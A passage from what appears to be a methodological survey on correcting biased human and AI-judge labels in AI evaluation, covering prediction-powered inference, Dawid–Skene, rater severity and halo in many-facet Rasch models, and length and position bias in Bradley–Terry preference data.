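Chen and colleagues compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two AI responses. They estimated how often users preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as AI judges. They had 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the audit, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times.

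The AI judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity adding up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. In some comparisons, the uncorrected 90% interval never contained the users' true preference rate. PPI++ intervals contained it about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. Because the rate must lie between 0 and 1, the Rogan–Gladen intervals gave almost no information about it.

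However, each audit contained 41 to 49 human votes, and the standard formula would give an interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide from those votes alone. With judges this weak and audits this small, the AI verdicts seem to have added nothing, even with the best method.

Lee and colleagues work out when an AI judge's verdicts, corrected with Rogan–Gladen, improve on human labels alone. If the judge has equal sensitivity and specificity, and its verdicts are free and unlimited, the corrected estimate is more precise only when the judge is right more than about 85% of the time. Even a judge that is right 90% of the time helps only if the true share of yes verdicts lies between 17% and 83%. None of the AI judges that Lee and colleagues evaluated on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer. Users' votes are hard to match because people often disagree about which response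 is better, so no judge could predict every vote.

The algebra is the same for human judges, but neither team tested any. People differ from AI judges in at least three relevant ways. Their verdicts are expensive, so an analyst has fewer unaudited ones to use. They also work in pools, so an analyst who corrects a pool's flag rate with average error rates must audit each reviewer in proportion to her workload. Finally, their error rates change over time. Anthropic's testers grew less vigilant during a session, so a sensitivity measured early would have made the Rogan–Gladen estimate far too low. A fresh random audit with PPI++ is therefore safer for estimating an overall rate from human verdicts.

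### Estimating error rates without reference labels

If several judges label the same outputs, their pattern of agreement reveals something about each one's error rates. Dawid and Skene published a method for using it in 1979. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the same procedure, which works as follows for yes-or-no verdicts:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output, use these to set a first base rate, and assume that every judge is almost always right.
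2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each output is unsafe, given all the verdicts on it.
3. Re-estimate the base rate and each judge's sensitivity and specificity, counting an output with a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of an unsafe output and 0.3 of an acceptable one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit to the verdicts stops improving.

Suppose that after a few rounds the estimated base rate of unsafe outputs is 20%. Ana has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, while Ben and Carla each have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90. Ana flags an output and the other two pass it. The odds that it is unsafe start at 0.25. Ana's flag multiplies them by 0.90/0.02 = 45, and each pass multiplies them by 0.40/0.90 = 0.44. The odds become 2.2, a probability of 69%, although the majority called the output safe. In the next round, the output counts as 0.69 of a miss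 for Ben and for Carla.

Two judges are too few to estimate the base rate and each judge's two error rates. Those are five unknowns, and the four possible patterns of verdicts give only three independent frequencies. Three judges give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns. The method also assumes that judges make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, so it treats an error they all share as the truth.

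STABLEVAL adds priors, which work like a few imaginary labels in each judge's record and keep estimated error rates from being exactly 0% or 100%. Unlike the Beta(18, 2) prior, which pulls a judge's rates towards the pool's average, these priors add the same number to every cell of her error table and so pull her rates towards guessing. With one imaginary label per cell, a judge who caught 14 of 20 unsafe outputs would get a sensitivity of 15/22, or 0.68, compared with 0.80 under the Beta(18, 2) prior. STABLEVAL's priors also seem weak. In one dataset, 169 judges gave about 17 labels each on average, yet the ten highest estimated accuracies are all above 99.5%.

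STABLEVAL also computes the final score differently. Dawid and Skene's method, as Bonagiri and colleagues implement it, picks the most probable label for each output. STABLEVAL keeps the probabilities and uses them to give each output partial credit, then averages the credit over a system's outputs.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested whether the resulting rankings of AI systems changed when they used random subsets of the judges. On MT-Bench, with 65 judges and six language models, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.26 under majority vote, 0.22 under Dawid–Skene and 0.20 under STABLEVAL. The three methods ranked the models identically when all the judges were included. Rankings never changed in two other datasets, covering abuse in conversations and factual errors in summaries, but each had only two systems to rank. On 39 medical summaries with two judges, STABLEVAL's rankings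 were the least stable, with an average standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the other two methods.

Stability is also a weak test, because a method that makes the same error with every subset of judges is perfectly stable. Accuracy can be measured only in the simulations, where the truth is known. The table gives the mean squared error of the systems' scores, multiplied by 1,000.

| Simulated setting | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | STABLEVAL |
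|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per output | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per output | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per output | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% of judges adversarial | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every setting. STABLEVAL did worse than majority vote with three labels per output and in several settings where few judges were biased, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently beats majority vote. An analyst who wants accurate pass rates should therefore start with Dawid–Skene and check its estimates against at least a small set of reference labels.

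### When people see a machine's label first

Developers often save time by showing people a label that a model proposes and asking them to accept or change it. People then choose that label more often than they would have without seeing it. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, measured this acceptance bias in four sets of ambiguous images and proposed a correction called CleverLabel. If a fraction P of people would choose a label unprompted, their model predicts that the fraction who accept it as a proposal is

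A = δ + (0.99 − δ) × P

where δ is the acceptance rate for a label that nobody would have chosen unprompted. Solving for P gives the correction:

P = (A − δ)/(0.99 − δ)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula with a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 1 − δ. CleverLabel also blends the result with information about which classes people tend to confuse. The table gives the average share of people who chose the proposed label.

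| Images | No proposal shown | Proposal shown | After correction | Measured δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 78.6% | 76.4% | 0.10 |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 74.9% | 0.22 |
| Mouse bones | 73.2% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 0.36 |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 0.58 |

The correction removed between 20% and 65% of the bias. Schmarje and colleagues used a δ of 0.1 throughout because they didn't expect users to know the exact value, and the correction removed the least bias where the measured δ was highest. For example, if 40% of people would choose a label unprompted and the true δ is 0.36, about 61% will accept the label when it's suggested. Correcting with 0.1 lowers that to 58%, while correcting with 0.36 would recover the 40%.

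The bias is therefore worth measuring on each task, by hiding the proposals for a random subset of items. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this when they relabelled four image datasets with at least 11 people per object. For kitchen objects in the COCO dataset, proposals raised the share of people choosing the proposed class by 16.8 percentage points, and correction reduced that increase to 7.2 points. In KITTI, a dataset of street scenes, people chose the proposed class slightly less often when they saw it as a proposal.

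The formula needs many reviewers per item. With one reviewer, A is either 0 or 1, and the corrected value equals A once the analyst limits it to between 0 and 1. Schmarje and colleagues found that this part of their method helped mainly with about 20 or more labels per image.

The correction also recovers the verdicts people would have given without seeing a proposal, and those may be wrong. Schmarje and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 people in which proposals made labelling both faster and more accurate, so undoing their influence there could make the labels worse. A developer with reference labels can avoid this problem by checking the assisted verdicts against them. If reviewers see an AI judge's verdict first, the analyst should estimate their sensitivity separately for outputs the judge called safe and those it called unsafe. A reviewer who tends to accept proposals will miss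 more of the unsafe outputs that the judge called safe.

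## Correcting ratings on a scale

In many projects, judges rate outputs from 1 to 7 on several criteria, such as accuracy and coherence. A rating has only seven possible values, and a one-point step can reflect a larger difference in quality in one part of the scale than in another. Researchers in educational testing have studied both problems for decades, because examiners mark essays in much the same way.

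### Severity, centrality and halo

A severe judge gives lower ratings than other judges for the same quality, and a lenient judge gives higher ones.

| Output deserves | Severe judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 |

These two judges rank the outputs identically but always differ by two points. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, point out that two equally good systems can get different ratings because one had a harsher judge. They suspect that this matters more in AI projects than in large testing companies, which train their examiners thoroughly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that the average scores of two trained human raters differed by 1% of the scale or less in four sets of English school essays. Among 11 AI judges, the gap between the highest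 and lowest average was 15% to 33% of the scale.

A judge with centrality overuses the middle of the scale.

| Output deserves | Judge gives | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 7 | 5 | −2 |

Her mean error is again zero, although she reduces the gap between the best and worst outputs from six points to two.

Halo occurs when one impression of an output affects a judge's ratings on every criterion. In the next table, a judge rates a fluent but inaccurate summary and a clumsy but accurate one.

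| Criterion | Fluent summary deserves | Judge gives | Clumsy summary deserves | Judge gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Coverage | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

Her errors on accuracy are +3 and −3, which also average zero. Yet she rates the inaccurate summary as more accurate than the other because its fluency impressed her.

Halo makes a judge's ratings on different criteria correlate, but real quality does too, because good outputs often do well on everything. An analyst therefore has to estimate how much correlation remains after allowing for quality, and the estimate depends heavily on the method. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, but the two groups had rated different essays on different criteria. When the AI judges and two human raters rated the same essays on the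 same criteria, no AI judge showed more halo than the more affected human. Asking an AI judge about each criterion in a separate call roughly halved its halo. People could similarly rate a whole batch for accuracy before starting on coherence, although Sunkavalli did not test this.

### Why subtracting a constant fails

Suppose a lenient judge using a 1-to-7 scale adds a point whenever she can. She gives a 7 both to outputs that deserve a 6 and to outputs that deserve a 7. Subtracting a point from her ratings corrects the first group but makes the second a point too low. Similarly, a severe judge who takes off a point whenever he can gives a 1 both to outputs that deserve a 1 and to outputs that deserve a 2, so adding a point to his ratings makes the worst outputs a point too high.

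The estimate of the constant also depends on which outputs the analyst audits. If six out of ten audited outputs deserve a 7, the lenient judge can overrate only the other four, and her mean error is 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from all her ratings then corrects too little in the middle of the scale and too much at the top. This case is realistic because the judges in the OpenAI data that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed gave many 7s.

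The steps of a scale may not be equal either. OpenAI's instructions for rating accuracy capped a summary's score at 5 if it made any claim, however small, that the article did not support. The step from 5 to 6 therefore separated summaries with unsupported claims from those without, while the step from 6 to 7 was a matter of degree.

Subtracting a constant can still work well when ratings aren't crowded at an end of the scale. Sunkavalli had 12 AI judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on five criteria, which added up to a total from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average errors ranged from +30 to −189 points, although their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. Subtracting each judge's mean error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, lowered the typical error from 191 to 160 points. A straight-line correction lowered it to 154, but the difference between the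 two corrections was too small to distinguish from chance. Matching the distribution of each judge's scores to that of the human scores lowered it only to 178.

A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the work, but this effect is easy to overestimate. On the Brazilian essays, the AI judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Some of that pattern would appear even if severity were constant, because the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human marked too harshly. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one human's scores and measured the AI judges' errors against another human's scores. The AI judges scored weak essays too high relative to strong ones on two of the four sets, showed no such pattern on the third, and showed the opposite pattern on the fourth.

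### The many-facet Rasch model

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each answer on a test from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. In the simplest, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty. The many-facet version extends this to judges and rating scales. It predicts the log-odds that a judge gives a rating of k instead of k − 1:

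log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

- θ is the quality of the output.
- δ is the difficulty of the criterion. If judges give high ratings for accuracy less readily than for coherence, accuracy has the larger δ.
- ρ is the severity of the judge. It has the opposite sign to b, so a severe judge has a positive ρ.
- τₖ is the threshold between ratings k − 1 and k, which allows some steps of the scale to be harder than others.

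All four are in logits, the units of log-odds. Suppose an output has a quality of 2.5, the criterion has a difficulty of 0.5, and the threshold between 5 and 6 is 1.5. For a lenient judge with a severity of −0.5, the log-odds of a 6 instead of a 5 are

2.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1

and for a severe judge with a severity of +0.5 they are

2.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 0

The lenient judge is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely to give a 6 as a 5, while the severe judge is equally likely to give either (e⁰ = 1).

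The two judges always differ by one logit, but the difference in points shrinks towards the ends of the scale. The table shows their average ratings when the six thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

| Quality minus difficulty | Lenient judge | Severe judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 4.50 | 3.50 | 0.99 |
| +3 | 6.67 | 6.22 | 0.45 |

To correct the ratings, the analyst estimates θ for each output, allowing for who rated it. The analyst can then convert this estimate to the original rating scale, as the average rating that a judge of average severity would give. For an output in the last row, that rating is 6.5.

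Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish give each judge her own thresholds, so the model also captures centrality. A judge who avoids the extremes needs a very good output to move from 6 to 7 and a very bad one to move from 2 to 1, so her thresholds are widely spread. Their standard deviation measures her centrality. The model has no term for halo.

Like any method for comparing judges who rate different items, the model requires shared outputs to link the judges. It estimates each judge's severity relative to the other judges unless the analyst adds reference labels.

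### Shrinking the severities

A plain Rasch analysis estimates each judge's severity separately. Giving the severities a prior distribution adds shrinkage. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) does this in a framework for assessing AI judges, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. Its model also places thresholds on a hidden scale, with slightly different mathematics. It treats each judge's leniency as a draw from a normal distribution, with one distribution for people and another for AI judges, and estimates both from the data. *LLM judges on trial*, a shorter account from the institute, gives noisy and limited data as a reason for using Bayesian methods.

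The weights are calculated in the same way as for numerical scores. If a judge's estimated severity from her ratings alone is 1.2 logits with a standard error of 0.6, and true severities have a mean of zero and an SD of 0.6, her weighted estimate is 0.6 logits.

Some analysts use a fixed prior instead. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives each AI system's ability a normal prior with an SD of 1, which steadies the estimate while the system has answered few questions. The same prior would give a severity of 0.88 for the judge above. That is too little shrinkage if judges vary by only 0.6, and a fixed prior can't correct for this because its SD isn't estimated from the data.

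Priors also keep the quality estimate finite when an output gets perfect scores. If an output gets a 7 from every judge on every criterion, a higher θ always fits the ratings better, so without a prior its estimated quality is infinite.

Dubois and colleagues use their model to find out why judges disagree. In one example, a standard measure of agreement was below zero, which is worse than chance. When they removed each judge's estimated leniency on the hidden scale and converted the results back into ratings, agreement was much higher, so most of the disagreement came from differences in leniency. The same framework can test whether an AI judge favours systems from its own model family. However, all the examples use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not whether it fits real judges.

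### OpenAI's summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to ratings from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's study of training a language model on people's preferences between summaries. Fifteen trained judges rated summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 on accuracy, coherence, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. The judges gave 6,312 ratings, each with a score on all four criteria.

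Two or more judges rated 371 of the summaries. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.50 for accuracy, 0.48 for coverage, 0.47 for overall quality and 0.31 for coherence. On accuracy, two judges gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but so many scores were 7s that much of that agreement would happen by chance.

Most judges had severities near zero. Three were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe judges, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

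The adjustment changed which systems ranked highest. By average rating, the best AI system was T5, a large model that had learned from example summaries. A model trained on news summaries came second, and a model trained with human feedback came third. After adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other systems and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish explain that the judges who rated the model now in first place were severe, and that one of them, Rater 10, avoided high scores. They conclude that the unadjusted ranking was misleading.

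This conclusion seems premature. Judges' severity can't explain all of the change, because part of it also appeared in a simpler statistical model with no terms for judges, which moved the leading human-feedback model from third place to second. A more serious problem is that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate statistical model to each system's ratings. They also tried a version with a term for the system, because systems can differ in quality, spread and difficulty of rating, but could not estimate it.

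### What puts the systems on one scale

Ratings alone can't determine where zero lies on a Rasch scale, just as they can't determine the relative severity of two groups of judges who share no items. If an analyst fits a separate Rasch model to each system's ratings, each fit therefore has its own zero.

Suppose two systems both have a true quality of 1. Judges with severities of 0 and 1 rate the first, and judges with severities of −1 and 0 rate the second. Fitting each system's ratings separately, with average severity set to zero, gives estimated qualities of 0.5 for the first system and 1.5 for the second. This gap of 1 is the whole difference in average severity between the two pairs of judges, which the adjustment was meant to remove. Setting average quality to zero instead would give every system the same average.

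Setting average severity to zero would give all the fits the same zero if the same judges rated every system and were equally severe each time. But Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's estimates of a judge's severity varied from system to system. Some of this variation is probably noise. Each system has about 330 ratings, or 22 per judge, from which the model estimates both the judge's severity and her thresholds. Few summaries were also rated by more than one judge. When each system is fitted separately, only these shared summaries can link the judges, and each system had about 20 of them to connect as many as 15 judges.

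A better approach is to fit one model to all the ratings, holding each judge's severity constant across systems, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. A separate system term would be hard to estimate, because each summary comes from only one system and its θ already includes that system's quality. This may be why the version with a system term failed. Dubois and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating each system's average quality directly, without a θ for every output.

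Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe their results as a proof of concept and recommend a larger study. Without reference labels, nobody can tell whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate than the original.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used anchoring to put people and AI judges on a common scale. They first fitted the model to a dataset in which 11,143 people had rated 50,070 social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness. They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the fitted values and estimated the severities of nine AI judges. Fixing these values made the AI judges' severities comparable with one another and with people's. All nine gave higher hatefulness ratings than the median person. Anchoring treats the human scale as correct, so any error that the human judges share becomes part of the scale.

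### When ratings don't fit the model

When a model fits the data badly, most statisticians change the model. In the Rasch tradition, as Sachdeva and Boudol explain, the data have to fit the model, and a poor fit is information about the questions, the judges or the quality the ratings are supposed to measure.

This position has a mathematical basis in the Rasch model. If the same judge rates two outputs on the same criterion, the difference between their log-odds is θ₁ − θ₂, so the comparison doesn't depend on which judge is chosen. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, lists this property, called specific objectivity, among the reasons for the model's special status.

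More flexible models lose it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a graded response model, which multiplies differences in quality by a discrimination parameter. The parameter is larger when ratings track quality more closely, and it can differ between versions of an AI judge's prompt. An analyst could use the same model for people, which would give erratic judges less influence. In a Rasch analysis, an erratic judge instead shows up as a poor fit, and the analyst has to decide whether to retrain or exclude her.

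Sachdeva and Boudol found that the AI judges' thresholds were out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide. For example, the step to "strongly agree" might have a lower threshold than the step to "agree", which suggests that the categories don't mark increasing degrees of hatefulness. The AI judges still agreed well with one another on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect), so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the misfit. The usual remedy is to merge categories. The dataset's creators had already reduced the genocide question to two answers because people's thresholds were faulty too.

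A single severity per judge also described the AI judges poorly. Of the 90 combinations of judge and question, 30 departed significantly from the model. The AI judges applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general severity predicted, but they were mostly more reluctant to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide. Their severity depended on whom a comment targeted, and all nine judges gave higher ratings than predicted to comments about Muslims. Subtracting one severity per judge would not correct these errors. The study covers one mostly English dataset, so the pattern may not hold for other tasks.

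Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied misfit, the distance between ratings and a model's predictions, in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted one many-facet model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 summaries and another to the ratings of 17 AI judges. They could compare the separate fits because a correlation doesn't depend on where each scale has its zero. The two sets of quality estimates had a correlation of 0.37. For misfit, measured for each summary and criterion, the correlation between people and AI judges was only 0.15. The AI judges' ratings were most erratic on factual consistency, while people's ratings were most erratic on coherence. A developer could use such results to decide to send factual checks to people, although large misfit can also mean that the many-facet model has left something out.

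Whether to revise the model or the rating task depends on what the developer can still change. If the model fits the ratings from a pilot poorly, that is a good reason to rewrite a criterion or merge categories before the project starts. If the ratings are old and the judges have left, a more flexible model may be the only way to use the data.

### Doubts about item response theory

Psychologists developed these models for tests that many people take. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that AI benchmarks involve fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that the systems' abilities may form clusters instead of a bell curve. They compared four estimation methods in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks, and faster ones could produce unreliable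 rankings when there were few systems or their abilities were not normally distributed.

One reply is to use more systems. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. It estimated the questions' difficulties from two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.992. But the 1,000 models represented only 50 combinations of model family and size, so both groups contained closely related models. This makes the high correlation weaker evidence about how a new kind of model would perform.

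Larger samples don't help if difficulty changes between languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same questions in several languages. In the simplest IRT model, the average rank correlation between languages' difficulty estimates was about 0.5 on both benchmarks. Within each language, estimates from different groups of language models agreed strongly, so noise can't explain the differences between languages. Similarly, an analyst who estimates the difficulty of rating criteria on English outputs shouldn't assume the estimates hold for Hindi outputs.

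The shortage of test-takers matters less for ratings, because the outputs take the place of test-takers and a project usually has thousands of them. But each output gets few ratings, so the choice of estimation method is important. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* avoids joint maximum likelihood, which estimates all the unknowns at once, because every new test-taker adds another unknown and the errors in the estimated difficulties never disappear. Likewise, every new output adds an unknown quality, θ. Treating these qualities as draws from a common distribution avoids the problem, but the assumed distribution then has to be roughly right.

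IRT models also assume that answers are independent once ability is fixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends IRT for analysing benchmarks but warns that this assumption can be doubtful for some. Halo violates the assumption in ratings. If one impression determines a judge's scores on all four criteria, the model counts that impression as four pieces of evidence, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish checked for leftover correlation between criteria and found a notable case in only one of the 19 systems, although they caution that four criteria are too few for a firm conclusion. An analyst who suspects halo can refit the model to the overall ratings alone. If the estimated severities change substantially, the other criteria were distorting them.

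## Correcting preferences between two outputs

Instead of rating outputs one at a time, judges can look at two and choose the better one. Write θ₁ for the quality of output A and θ₂ for the quality of output B. If the same judge scores both, the difference between her scores is

(θ₁ + b + ε₁) − (θ₂ + b + ε₂) = (θ₁ − θ₂) + (ε₁ − ε₂)

When one person compares two outputs, her severity affects both equally, so a harsh judge and a lenient one who agree about quality will make the same choice. Bunching scores in the middle of the scale doesn't change the choice either, as long as better outputs still get higher scores. Raj proves that correcting a person's offset and slope can't change which of two responses scores higher, provided the slope is positive. In PRISM, the reward model predicted 68.3% of people's choices correctly with or without individual corrections.

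Severity doesn't cancel if a developer builds pairs from different judges' ratings.

### Biases that remain

A bias remains in the comparison if it favours one output over the other. A judge may prefer the answer she reads first, the longer or more confident one, or the one that agrees with her own opinion. Agreement is the hardest of these to measure. The same answer can agree with one judge and contradict another, so the analyst can't rely on the text alone and has to ask judges for their opinions beforehand.

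Researchers noticed the effects on trained models early. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, noted that RLHF for helpfulness consistently made models' answers longer. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied how assertive answers were and found that assertiveness distorted people's perception of factual errors. They also found preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

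*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) estimates several such effects together, using votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. In an analysis of bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more bold than its rival had 27.0% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19.0% after accounting for other formatting, and to 11.0% after also accounting for length and features of the language. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds, which would raise an even chance of winning to only 52%. The model labelled A won 49.94% of the votes, so there was no sign of position bias, but this may be a weak test because the researchers describe the dataset as balanced by construction.

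### The Bradley–Terry model with a bias term

Bradley and Terry published the standard model of such choices in 1952. If d is the difference in quality, θ₁ − θ₂, measured in logits, then

probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Two equally good outputs each win half the time, and an output that is better by one logit wins 73% of the time. To allow for length bias, the analyst adds a term to the log-odds:

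log-odds of choosing A = d + cⱼ × x

where x is the length of A minus the length of B and cⱼ is judge j's length coefficient. Position works the same way, with an x of +1 when A comes first and −1 when it comes second.

Most judges make too few comparisons for the analyst to estimate cⱼ well from their own votes, so the analyst should shrink each estimate towards the pool's average. Suppose coefficients average 0.3 logits per 100 words across the pool, with an SD of 0.2. If Ana's own votes give 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2, the weight on that estimate is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, and her shrunken estimate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

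Ana now compares A with B, and A is 200 words longer. Her length term is 0.5 × 2 = 1 logit. If the answers are equally good, she will choose A 73% of the time, and an analyst who ignores length will conclude that A is better by 1 logit.

The length term also changes what the analyst should learn from a single vote. Suppose that before the rater votes, A is equally likely to be one logit better or one logit worse than B, and that all of her length preference is bias. The table gives the probability that the answer she chooses is the better one.

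| Ana chooses | Without length term | With length term |
|---|---|---|
| A, the longer answer | 73% | 64% |
| B, the shorter answer | 73% | 81% |

If a rater tends to prefer longer answers, her vote for the longer of two answers is weaker evidence that it is better, because her bias could explain the vote, while a vote for the shorter one is stronger evidence because she made it despite her bias.

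### When longer answers are also better

The calculation assumed that Ana's whole length coefficient was bias. In practice, people may choose longer answers because they are more complete. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, studied MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 choices by 227 people. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, it won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). This could be entirely bias, entirely quality or any mixture, because for any number k

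d + cⱼx = (d + kx) + (cⱼ − k)x

The analyst can move k logits per unit of length from every judge's bias into the quality of the answers without changing the probability of any vote, so votes alone can't separate the judges' shared length bias from quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that more data doesn't solve this kind of problem.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes determine the differences between judges' coefficients, provided that chains of shared comparisons connect the judges. An analyst who has only votes can therefore say that Ana's preference for length is 0.2 logits per 100 words above the pool average. Removing that difference makes her votes comparable with her colleagues', but leaves the pool's average preference for length in the data. The difference may also be a considered preference for detail rather than a bias.

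Zilinskas and colleagues estimated a length coefficient from votes by assuming that each AI system has one level of quality, regardless of how long a particular answer is. If a system's longer answers are better, the coefficient will include the effect of their higher quality. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 systems by at least ten places in the ranking, but comparisons with external benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings, which seems right because nobody knows how much of the adjustment removed bias.

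### Ways to separate bias from quality

Position bias is easy to correct because the order of two answers has nothing to do with their quality. If Ana chooses answer A 70% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0.20. Their average, 0.52, is the quality difference, and half the gap between them, 0.32, is her position bias. This assumes that she judges the pair afresh the second time, so it is better to show her the two orders some time apart or to use many similar pairs.

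Randomising the order of the two outputs usually corrects for position bias well enough, without repeating any pair. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) randomised the order and fitted one position effect for all the features on which items were compared. When it fitted a separate effect for each feature, the effects differed significantly, but the items' scores changed by a median of only 1% of their spread.

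*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that AI judges' position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. A position effect that is constant in logits would produce the same pattern. For example, an effect of 0.5 logits raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 62%, but a 95% chance only to 97%.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct length bias. Comparing only answers of similar length can, because the difference in length, x, is then close to zero and the bias drops out whatever its size. These matched pairs can rank answers of similar length, but they can't show whether long answers are better than short ones. They can rank AI systems that produce both long and short answers if each system's advantage is the same at every length. Answers of equal length may still differ in formatting or tone.

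Comparisons by experts can be used to estimate how much of ordinary judges' preference for longer answers is bias. If ordinary judges choose the longer answer 73% of the time and experts choose it 60% of the time on the same pairs, the judges' excess preference for length is roughly 0.6 logits. About 100 expert comparisons would measure the experts' log-odds with a standard error of 0.2. As with any reference label, the estimate will treat the experts' own length bias as a difference in quality.

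Analysts can also use reference comparisons to check a judge's accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is the right choice, minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge who is right on 85% of the first group and 65% of the second has a bias of 20 percentage points. But if the right answers in the first group are better by wider margins than those in the second, a judge with no length bias will show a gap too.

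### What a reward model learns from biased votes

Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model on votes from many judges, and the model has no information about who cast each vote. If all the judges favour length by one logit, the model can predict their votes best by adding one logit to the scores of longer responses, as if length were quality. Position bias can't enter the scores this way because a reward model typically scores each response separately. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) left reward models out of its comparison of judges because five of its nine bias tests would not apply to models that score responses separately.

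Biases that differ between judges partly cancel when their votes are pooled. Suppose output A is one logit better than output B and also longer. Ben favours length by one logit and Carla dislikes it by one logit, so Ben chooses A 88% of the time and Carla 50%. If they cast equal numbers of votes, A wins 69% of them. This correctly identifies A as better but understates its lead, because 69% corresponds to a quality difference of only 0.8 logits. The cancellation depends on workloads, because each judge's bias is weighted by their share of the votes.

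Ferrara and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train a language model on votes without a separate reward model. They signed the responses with first names that Americans associate with women or men and with black or white people. Sixty simulated judges then voted with known biases, which averaged about one logit towards the women's names and one towards the black-coded names, though a third of the judges favoured the white-coded names.

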